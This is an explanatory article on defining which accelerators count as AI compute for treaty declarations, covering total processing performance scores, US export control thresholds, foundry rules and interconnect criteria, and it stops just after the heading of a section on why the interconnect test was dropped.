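# Which accelerators count as AI compute when a mixed data center makes a declaration

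## Why does a declaration need a definition of AI compute?

AI compute is the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to limit or monitor the most capable models, and the drafts rely heavily on controlling the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

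There are practical reasons to monitor hardware. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) starts from the point that frontier AI requires it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-end chips are bulky in quantity and "relatively specialized", whereas data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has countless other uses.

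The word "relatively" is a problem because the chips that train models also simulate weather, render film frames and mine cryptocurrency, often in the same building. The parties have to agree which chips belong in a registry before anyone can fill it in.

### Chips, jobs and number formats

An accelerator is a chip built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which manufacturers first developed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. A central processor (CPU) handles a wider variety of instructions but does far fewer operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has become a common unit of comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et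 al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training sets them by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting every parameter to shrink the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results for months, while an inference service can run many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. But both jobs consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, so one chip can usually do either. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI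 Development* that some manufacturers make chips that excel at training or at inference, but they don't usually try to make them bad at the other.

Number formats matter to a definition of AI compute. A format is the number of bits (binary digits) that the chip uses for each number. A 64-bit format keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, which many scientific simulations need because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. A 16-bit format keeps about three digits, an 8-bit format has at most 256 distinct values, and a 4-bit format has at most 16. Neural networks tolerate this low precision well, and developers use shorter formats because they need less memory and circuitry and let the chip process more numbers per second. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

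An accelerator's speed depends on the number format it uses, so a rule that sets a threshold in operations per second must also name the format. Otherwise, two honest operators can report different figures for the same card. US export controls handle this with a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length. Scher and colleagues face the same problem when counting the operations in a training run, and they take the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total in the format used.

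Accelerators are rarely used alone. A typical server holds eight of them, and some newer designs fill a rack, like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs closely enough to act almost as one machine. The links that carry data between chips, within or between servers, are called the interconnect. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job. Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster, which is equipment, from the data center, the facility that houses it. One data center may contain several clusters, and a single job may spread over several data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite the Gemini models, which Google trained on groups of 4,096 TPUs in more than one facility.

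### A mixed hall

A cloud company might rent out the machines in one large hall by the hour. In such a hall, several rows of eight-GPU servers answer chatbot queries during the day, and at night, when traffic falls, the company uses some of them to train an updated model. A university rents the next row for a climate simulation. An animation studio renders a film on racks of graphics cards, and another tenant mines cryptocurrency on similar cards. Ordinary CPU servers in the same hall handle email and payroll.

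An observer outside the building could not tell which machines in this hall count as AI compute. The electricity meter would show a high load that barely changes between day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same flat profile. Inspecting the hall from inside would be of limited help, because the university's GPUs may be the same model as the chatbot's, and the two tenants may swap machines next month.

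Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, states should avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because mixing makes it harder to verify what the chips are doing. But Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that operators often mix the two already, and that separating them might be more trouble than inspecting a mixed building. This seems right, so a definition of AI compute has to work in mixed data centers.

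### What the list is for

A declaration is a statement by an operator or a state to a verifier, the body that checks compliance. A chip is declarable if the declaration must list it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". An inventory that lists the chips in a particular building by serial number is about as concrete as such claims get.

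Declarations have many precedents in arms control. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each, and under the 1991 START I treaty the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic arms were. Scher and colleagues model their register on this practice. Each state would have 120 days to report the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the AI chips in every cluster above a set size, then update the register at least every 90 days.

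The list gives verifiers something to compare with other evidence, so they can spot discrepancies. Suppose sales records show that 50,000 accelerators went to a country, but its declarations account for only 46,000. The verifier can then ask about the other 4,000. Or suppose an inspector opens a rack and finds a serial number that the register places in another city. The verifier can then ask why the chip is there.

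Rough records of this kind already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located facilities housing only about 15 percent of the total, although it searched only large sites. Owners are therefore easier to find than buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter a control regime through declarations, with investigations reserved for capacity that stays hidden.

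Baker and colleagues, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), require a declaration to be correct and complete. They also distinguish declarations of ownership, which reveal where the chips are, from declarations of use, which reveal information about models, data and code and are far more sensitive. A cheat could therefore hide hardware, or declare the hardware and hide a job on it, and each needs a different remedy. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a data center so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs explain it. The method applies to clusters the verifier already knows about, and the paper treats undeclared hardware as a separate problem.

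Under that division of labor, a lot depends on the inventory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks on chip use have the same limit, because they cannot cover work that starts and finishes in a secret data center. If the definition leaves a chip out, its owner can omit it from the inventory without having to hide it.

### Too narrow, too wide

Baker and colleagues write that the scope should ideally include all compute that would enable serious violations "while excluding all the rest". They think large data centers full of leading GPUs are clearly in scope, but that there are many edge cases, and they list where to draw the line as an open research problem.

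A definition that is too narrow lets owners omit chips that could train a prohibited model. Omitting them breaks no reporting rule, so there is no discrepancy to find. Such gaps also tend to grow, because anyone planning a violation will buy hardware that falls just outside the definition. Scher and Thiergart worry in particular that people could pool hardware that looks harmless in small quantities, whether modest clusters in many cities or, eventually, consumer gaming cards.

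A definition that is too wide fails more slowly. Under the draft treaty, the owner of any listed chip must give 14 days' notice before moving it and wait for approval, and a broken card counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Listed chips that do no AI work still need explaining. Baker and colleagues suggest that the climate modelers in the mixed hall might move their job to other kinds of chips, help the verifier classify it from its code or data traffic, or open it to inspection if nothing in it is sensitive. Each of these is tolerable for a few large users but would be absurd if applied to every graphics card in a country.

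Without a definition, inspectors would also have too many sites to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as the most straightforward method, with the strongest precedent, but also as labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for roughly 100 H100s. Most of them have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart put AI's share of data-center power below 20 percent in 2024, and warn that a rule covering all medium and large data centers would include some that run governments' classified networks. States would resist inspections there for reasons unrelated to AI, and their resistance could cause the agreement to fail.

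How a negotiator should trade one error against the other depends largely on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart expect the danger from AI to outweigh the cost of monitoring in most cases, which favors a broad definition. Baker and colleagues consider only activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips, partly because a much lower limit would intrude on consumer hardware. They differ largely because they have different prohibitions in mind. A rule against only the largest training runs can ignore a lot of hardware that a near-total halt would have to cover, so negotiators need to agree on what is prohibited before they can settle the definition.

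A vague definition causes problems of its own, whether it is broad or narrow. If the 4,000 missing chips turn up and the state replies that they are workstation cards and were never "AI chips", the verifier needs a written definition that settles whether they count.

### What hardware can do and what it is doing

A definition can count capacity or activity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer, gives the standard formula for activity:

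computation used = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. At 40 percent utilization, a plausible figure for training, 1,000 H100s training a model for 30 days perform about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The month's total would be half as large if the same chips served a chatbot at 20 percent utilization, and zero if they were switched off.

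A data center's capacity depends on the number and peak speed of its accelerators, which are properties of the hardware. Utilization and active seconds depend on how the operator chooses to use that hardware, and can change from one day to the next. An inventory of capacity therefore stays accurate until someone moves a chip, but it treats climate modelers the same as a chatbot company. An inventory of activity would exempt the climate modelers, but someone would have to keep checking that they hadn't switched to other work. How much this matters depends largely on conversion time, which is how long it takes to switch hardware from a permitted or undeclared use to training.

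Scher and colleagues write that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they go by capacity. They add up a cluster's operations per second and require monitoring if the chips *could* be configured to train or run AI. This is sensible, but their register still lists "AI chips". The draft describes these as chips designed primarily for AI, possibly along with others that "can be effectively repurposed". It leaves the full definition to an unwritten annex, so somebody still has to decide whether the studio's graphics cards count toward the total.

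### Four criteria and how to judge them

Existing rules and proposals offer four ways of deciding, alone or in combination:

- Chip performance: a chip is declarable if its arithmetic speed, or a score built from it, exceeds a set figure.
- Interconnect: a chip is declarable if it can exchange data with other chips fast enough to take part in large-scale training.
- Cluster size: chips are declarable once enough of them stand together, or share a network, to add up to a set capacity.
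- Use: a chip is declarable if its operator trains or runs AI models on it.

The most developed definitions are in US export controls, which specify the chips a company needs a license to sell abroad. Scher and Thiergart adopt those criteria for simplicity. The criteria carry over well in part, because a chip model's score means the same thing in a registry as on a license application. But a license covers particular goods sold to a particular buyer, while a declaration has to cover all the chips already in the data center, including those bought before any rule existed and those a country makes for itself and never exports.

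The first requirement for a declaration criterion is that an outsider can check it, preferably without reading the operator's code. A model number on a circuit board is easy to check this way, but the purpose of a calculation is hard to check.

The definition also has to withstand attempts to evade it, and how difficult evasion is matters more than whether it is possible. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that might run its chips at 20 percent utilization instead of 40 to make training look like inference. The training run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined government might well accept.

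The criterion's two errors, what it misses and what it wrongly includes, can only be judged against real workloads such as those in the mixed hall. Finally, a figure that separates dangerous hardware from the rest today may not do so in a few years, because chips get faster and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. US officials issued their first performance criteria for AI chips in October 2022 and had to rewrite them within about a year.

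## How does total processing performance decide which chips count?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that writes and administers export controls, changed how it scores chips in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its 2022 rule had multiplied a chip's bit length by its trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Commenters said that the rule never defined an operation and that the score could be calculated in several ways. The Bureau agreed and switched to total processing performance (TPP), which it still uses.

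### Working out the score

The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The matrix multiplications in training and inference consist of this step repeated many times.

The 2 comes from an industry habit. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets, so a chip that performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second appears there with 990 trillion operations. Doubling MacTOPS gives the datasheet figure back, which means that anyone with the datasheet can work out the score. For the H100, at 16 bits:

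2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed that a chip gains from shorter numbers. At 8 bits, the H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 1,980 × 8 is again 15,840. The offset is exact only if halving the bit length exactly doubles the speed, which isn't true of every chip. Exporters therefore use whichever format gives the highest score, under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

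The same definition also covers some details that would matter in a declaration. The speed is a theoretical peak, in practice the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its literature. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in length, the longer one sets the bit length, and if a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. Speed gained from sparsity doesn't count. Many accelerators can skip some of the zeros in "sparse" tables, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed. For the H100 this is twice the ordinary speed, so an operator who copied it from the datasheet would double the chip's score.

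### From a score to a threshold

A limit on TPP alone leaves an obvious way around it. A quarter of an H100 would score 3,960, under the limit of 4,800 that the Bureau had set in 2022, and a buyer could simply order four. To stop people "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", the Bureau added a second figure in 2023, at the same time as it dropped a test of interconnect speed:

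performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Exporters measure its area in square millimeters and include only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in nearly all advanced chips of the past decade. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding memory or cheap older silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19.5. A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the score and a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.5.

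Category 3A090 of the US control list uses both figures. The thresholds below come from the Bureau's full text of February 2025, and the changes it announced in November 2026 include no new thresholds.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
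| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

A chip falls into the category if it satisfies any one row. Paragraph a is for what the Bureau considers the most powerful data-center chips, and paragraph b is for weaker ones that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large systems. (A third paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory and doesn't use TPP.)

A data-center chip on a single die has to score under 2,400 to stay out of both paragraphs, and a small one has to score under 1,600, so the 4,800 figure that gets most of the attention is a bit misleading for data-center chips. A chip that scores between 2,400 and 4,800 stays out only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, and the machines that print chips can expose only about 850 at a time. Below 2,400 the density limit rises to 3.2, and a die of 750 square millimeters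 is always large enough to stay under it.

Nvidia's H20, a cut-down version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a total processing performance of 2,368 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 2.9. Both the performance and the density are just below the thresholds in paragraph b, almost certainly by design.

The rule also excludes any chip with a TPP below 1,600, however high its performance density. A chip with a tenth of an H100's TPP would score 1,584 and be excluded, even though ten of them have the same total TPP as one H100. Wiring ten small chips together adds expense, uses more power and reduces speed, so few companies would do it for profit, but a state that wants to keep hardware off a register might accept those drawbacks. Basing declarations on the total TPP of everything on a site could weaken the incentive to do this.

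### "Designed or marketed"

The data-center clause, in a note to the entry, exempts a chip from both paragraphs if it scores below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". So only the 4,800 figure matters for chips that the manufacturer sells for desktops and laptops, and a few gaming cards come close to it or cross it. The Bureau added the note so that the expanded thresholds would not catch more and more non-data-center chips over time.

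This rule is reasonable for an exporter, who often can't know where a chip will end up. It works badly in a declaration, because an inspector in the data center can see where the chip is installed. If the animation studio in the mixed hall renders on cards that score 3,000 each and are marketed for workstations, it could leave the whole rack out under the US wording. A registry would do better to replace "designed or marketed for" with "installed in", which would also avoid disputes about how a chip was marketed.

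Export law also depends on the device that contains the chip. A general-purpose computer with even one 3A090 chip falls under a matching control. When a commenter asked for an exemption, the Bureau refused, because exporters could otherwise avoid the rule by building controlled chips into larger machines. But the Bureau does not classify routers, network switches or DNA sequencing appliances as computers, so the control on computers may not apply to them, regardless of the chips inside. An inventory by serial number should probably count the chip whatever device contains it.

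The two-tier structure might be worth keeping. Under the 2023 rule, exporters of paragraph b data-center chips to China could notify the Bureau in advance instead of applying for a full license. A declaration could similarly require serial numbers and locations for paragraph a chips but only a count per building for paragraph b chips. The lists of destinations that take up much of the export rules would have no equivalent in a declaration, because a chip counts the same whoever owns it.

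### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) used TPP for a different purpose, to decide how officials review license applications. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse a license to send 3A090 chips to China. Since January 15, 2026, they have reviewed applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the processor's working memory, and the speed of reading from it often limits inference.

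The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and it also covers less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The MI325X is near both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

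None of this changes which chips 3A090 covers. An H200's total processing performance is still more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its exporter still needs a license. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that China will receive no more than half as much of the product as US customers have. These are trade policy conditions and don't belong in an inventory.

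Two other parts of the rule are more useful, and one is the Bureau's definition of bandwidth. Total DRAM bandwidth includes the memory stacks inside the chip's package and separate graphics memory outside it. Any link between the chip and DRAM must be counted either in this total or in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't avoid counting some of it by moving the memory further away. A declaration that recorded bandwidth would need the same precaution.

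Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must also test the chips to confirm that their TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and packaged memory capacity are no higher than the application claims. The laboratory can test a representative sample if it picks the sample itself. It must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, and it can have no financial stake in any party to the sale. The applicant also has to explain any change to the chip model's specifications since launch.

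This would carry over well, because an operator who wants to avoid a register has the same motive to understate a chip's performance as an exporter who wants a license. A verifier could test a few cards from a hall and apply the result to every card of that model. The main change would be the choice of laboratory. Neither China nor the United States would accept an arrangement in which only the other country's firms may test its chips, so the parties would need a joint laboratory or the right to test the same samples separately.

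### Presuming that a chip counts

Unlike the exporters discussed so far, a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, often doesn't know how fast a chip is. The customer supplies the design and states its performance, and a customer who wants controlled chips has a reason to understate it.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the original version of its foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), why foundries have trouble telling whether a chip exceeds the performance thresholds. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze the customer's confidential design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order a modest die and pay another company to package it into a product that exceeds the thresholds. The Bureau had previously told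 foundries to be suspicious of designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds.

The new rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip from the 16/14-nanometer generation of manufacturing or a later one, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that the designer meant it for data centers. To ship the chip as uncontrolled, the company needs evidence that it isn't. The Bureau's February 2025 text allows three routes:

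- A designer whom the US government has approved, or who qualifies as "authorized", attests to the chip's TPP and performance density.
- A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor count.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (The text has no separate figure for 2028.)

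The transistor count doesn't have to be exact. The company can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million, for instance, dies with a total area under 300 square millimeters pass without further work. This method usually overstates the count, but a chip that passes on the high estimate would also pass on the true number. For close cases, the company can run design software on the chip's layout file. The Bureau preferred these measures because a foundry knows at once which process it is using and can settle the transistor count with the packaging company.

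"Authorized" designer is a temporary status for chip designers while the government reviews applications for approval. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report information about it. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, an applicant can keep the status for only 180 days.

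The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since narrowed the transistor routes for designers in places that need a license for advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change took effect on November 19, 2026, and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

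The South Korean trade article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that both transistor routes are now closed if the designer or its parent is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or one of the US government's country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. Only the route through an approved or authorized designer is left. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Korean packaging companies stand to lose business as a result.

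### Could a declaration reverse the burden of proof?

A presumption is attractive because ambiguity would count against the party that has the information. In the earlier example, a state failed to account for 4,000 chips and then said they were workstation cards. Under the presumption, those chips would count until the state showed otherwise. An operator with an unlabeled board in its racks would also have a reason to identify it.

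But the foundry rule relies on a small number of gatekeepers. Few companies can manufacture advanced chips, and only 24 packaging companies in the world are approved, six of them Korean. These manufacturers and packagers have the chip itself and its process records. A data-center operator has neither a wafer nor a layout file, and may own dozens of models from many suppliers. If each operator had to prove its case separately, the verifier would receive thousands of bad proofs about the same few hundred products.

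The transistor limit is also much too coarse to separate AI chips from other processors in a server hall. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, and large server CPUs are on a similar scale. The foundry rule works despite this because well-known designers can vouch for their own chips. Rivals in an arms-control agreement have no shared list of trusted designers, and if a state owns both the foundry and the data center, the foundry's attestation is not independent evidence for the state's declaration.

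A workable version would probably apply the presumption to chip models rather than individual chips. The parties would keep a common list of models with tested scores. Any unlisted accelerator or processor made with a modern manufacturing process would have to be declared until someone submitted samples. One test would clear every copy of a model, so most operators would never have to prove anything. For a chip without trustworthy documentation, the verifier could open a sample, measure the die, identify the manufacturing process, and make the same high estimate of the transistor count that foundries make now. This would clear small chips with little work and leave the large ones for performance testing.

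### Server processors over the line

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has used datasheets and news articles to compare more than 900 AI chip products with the US thresholds, which gives a rough idea of how long such a list would be. It concentrated on products with a TPP of at least 1,600. The dataset is good evidence that classifying chips by model is practical, although CSET couldn't find the die area of some chips and so couldn't calculate their density.

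CSET's analysis also found that 3A090 may cover some CPUs, because its wording applies to any chip whose score is high enough. CSET thinks officials probably didn't intend to control CPUs, and the Bureau's list of examples includes graphics, tensor and neural processors but no general-purpose ones. CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which it groups with the CPUs, may need a full license for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appear to fall in the tier that needs only advance notice.

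CPUs have reached the thresholds because designers now build matrix multiplication units into them. Running a model on the CPU can be easier than moving the data to a separate accelerator and back, especially when a user is waiting for a reply. CSET notes that Alibaba Cloud has advertised Xeons for running AI models and that the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. As far as CSET knows, companies use CPUs mainly for inference rather than training. CSET expects the share of CPUs over the threshold to grow.

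CPU datasheets rarely give a figure in trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated one:

operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed

With the clock speed in gigahertz, this gives billions of operations per second. A CPU typical of recent top-end Xeons has 64 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At a boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz, it reaches about 380 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 3,040. At a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990. If its dies cover 1,500 square millimeters, it falls under paragraph b of 3A090 at the higher score and outside 3A090 at the lower one.

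The Bureau hadn't told companies which clock speed to use, and CSET asked it to set a standard. CSET used the manufacturer's published boosted speed for all cores when there was one. A declaration would also have to specify which clock speed to use.

The servers that handle email and payroll in the mixed hall could therefore be declarable. The data-center clause doesn't exclude them, since Intel sells Xeons for data centers. Negotiators could exempt CPUs by name, but that would give designers a reason to attach ever larger AI units to something they call a CPU. Or they could limit declarations to paragraph a chips, which would exclude the 13 Xeons but also every accelerator in paragraph b. Lighter reporting for CPUs seems better than either, at least while companies don't train large models on them.

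### TPP as a test for declarations

TPP meets the requirement that an outsider can check it, because once the parties agree on each accelerator model's score, an inspector needs only the model number on the board.

The main weakness of total processing performance is that the US definition relies on the manufacturer's own highest claim. That is fairly safe when the manufacturer wants to attract customers, but a state-owned chipmaker whose products go only into state data centers has no such incentive and may not publish a datasheet at all. Its chips would have to be tested to get a score.

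Testing is also limited because it measures the chip as it is configured that day. CSET expects American companies to respond to controls on CPUs by switching off the AI units in models for China. Intel similarly disabled a unit in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first with microcode (low-level software) and later by physically cutting the circuit. Nvidia also disabled cores or interconnect channels to make the H20 and several other chips for China. An owner can't restore a cut circuit but might be able to reverse a software lock after the inspectors leave, so a declaration should score a software-locked chip at its unlocked speed.

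TPP is a theoretical peak, so real performance is nearly always lower. CSET notes that its CPU figures assume good cooling, data that is always ready in the chip's registers, and operations that never wait for one another. An inventory is meant to state the most the hardware could do, so this gap matters less there than in comparisons between chips, where two designs with equal scores can come much closer to their peaks on some jobs than on others.

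Total processing performance (TPP) does not include memory speed. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 reads its memory over 40 percent faster, which lets it serve some models noticeably faster. TPP also leaves out networking, so a lone H100 under a researcher's desk counts the same as one of 10,000 in a training cluster. A chip's TPP is also the same whether it runs a climate simulation or a chatbot.

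A high score also doesn't separate every chip that can train a significant model from every chip that can't. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that scores about 2,000. Its die is 815 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 2.5, so it falls outside both paragraphs of 3A090. A declaration could include the V100 by dropping the density test and counting every chip in a data center that scores above 1,600. But the 64-core CPU in the example above scores 1,990 even at its base speed, so this change would also add servers that run payroll to the register.

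## Can interconnect separate training hardware from the rest?

TPP doesn't measure networking, and a chip without fast connections to other accelerators can't be used in a large training run, so interconnect is an obvious second criterion. US export controls used it alongside performance for about a year and then dropped it.

### Why large training runs need fast links

The simplest way to spread training over many machines is to give each worker a full copy of the model and its own share of the examples. A worker may be one server or several hundred accelerators. Each worker calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter. The workers then average their gradients and update their copies, which keeps the copies identical. They do this at every step, and a large run can have 100,000 steps or more.

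The gradient has one number for each parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, that comes to 140 gigabytes. Workers often do the averaging in a ring, where each one passes pieces of its gradient to its neighbor. The first trip around the ring adds the pieces up and the second hands out the totals, so each worker sends almost twice the size of the gradient:

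2 × 140 GB = 280 GB per step

Network speeds are usually given in gigabits, and a byte is eight bits, so a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries 50 GB per second. It needs about 6 seconds to send 280 GB, while a 25 Gbit/s link needs about 90 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers would take about six and a half days on the fast link and 104 days on the slow one.

A worker with 256 H100s running at 40 percent utilization needs about 4 seconds to process a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If it had only a 25 Gbit/s link, its accelerators would be idle more than 95 percent of the time, waiting for gradients to transfer. Operators avoid this by installing many network cards and sending part of the gradient while the accelerators are still computing the rest.

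A chatbot service exchanges much less data with the outside world, because its users send and receive text. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each H800 GPU that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to serve its models can process up to 9,213 prompt tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, 256 of these GPUs would take in about 10 megabytes (less than a tenth of a gigabit) per second.

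The GPUs that serve a large model need fast links to one another. DeepSeek processes prompts on groups of 32 GPUs and generates answers on groups of 144, and it connects the servers in each group at 400 Gbit/s. Fast links inside a group of accelerators therefore don't show that the group is for training, and heavy traffic between groups is better evidence of training.

### Chip links and network links

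Accelerators in the same server or rack usually exchange data over special short-range links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, gives an H100 GPU 900 GB/s of bandwidth, or 450 GB/s in each direction. Data travels between servers over a network such as InfiniBand, which supercomputers also use, or high-speed Ethernet. A 400 Gbit/s network card carries 50 GB/s in each direction, a ninth of the NVLink speed.

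NVLink is part of the chip, so its maximum speed is the same for every chip of a given model and appears on the datasheet. Network speed depends on cards, cables and switches that the operator buys separately and can replace.

A rule could make a chip declarable if the chip's own links exceed a set speed, which is how the US rule worked. It could instead use the network to decide where a cluster ends, by adding up all the accelerators connected at more than, say, 25 or 100 Gbit/s. These criteria can give opposite results. A lone H100 exceeds a chip-level threshold of 600 GB/s, while 10,000 cards without NVLink all fall below it, even if a fast network joins them into one cluster.

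### The 600 GB/s threshold

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of October 2022, category 3A090 covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The transfer rate was the total in both directions across all inputs and outputs, excluding links to the chip's working memory. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rule by limiting the rate in software. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-center GPU, just met both thresholds, with 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a performance score of 4,992.

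Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with its chip-to-chip links cut to 400 GB/s. In a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2022), a company spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Fortune (2023) called Nvidia's approach a "clever tweak" followed by a new label.

The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper on the hardware behind one of DeepSeek's models, reports that Nvidia reduced its NVLink speed from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds at most 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is under the threshold. Nvidia also reduced the chip's 64-bit speed but kept the H100's full 16-bit speed, so the H800's score was more than three times the 4,800 limit. Because the rule covered only chips that met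 both conditions, the slower links were enough to exempt it.

DeepSeek used these chips to train DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that was among the best openly available when it came out in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. Its engineers worked around the slower NVLink in several ways:

- They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each multiplication among several chips and makes them exchange partial results within every layer of the model.
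- They used pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different chips, so that each chip passes on only its finished results.
- They scheduled the work so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and reported that they could fully hide the main transfers in this way.
- They fitted each server with eight 400 Gbit/s network cards, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes as compensation for the lost NVLink speed.

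A server with eight cards could send the 280 GB from the earlier example in 0.7 seconds. The H800's slower links between chips made more work for DeepSeek's engineers but didn't prevent its use in large-scale training.

### Why the regulator dropped it

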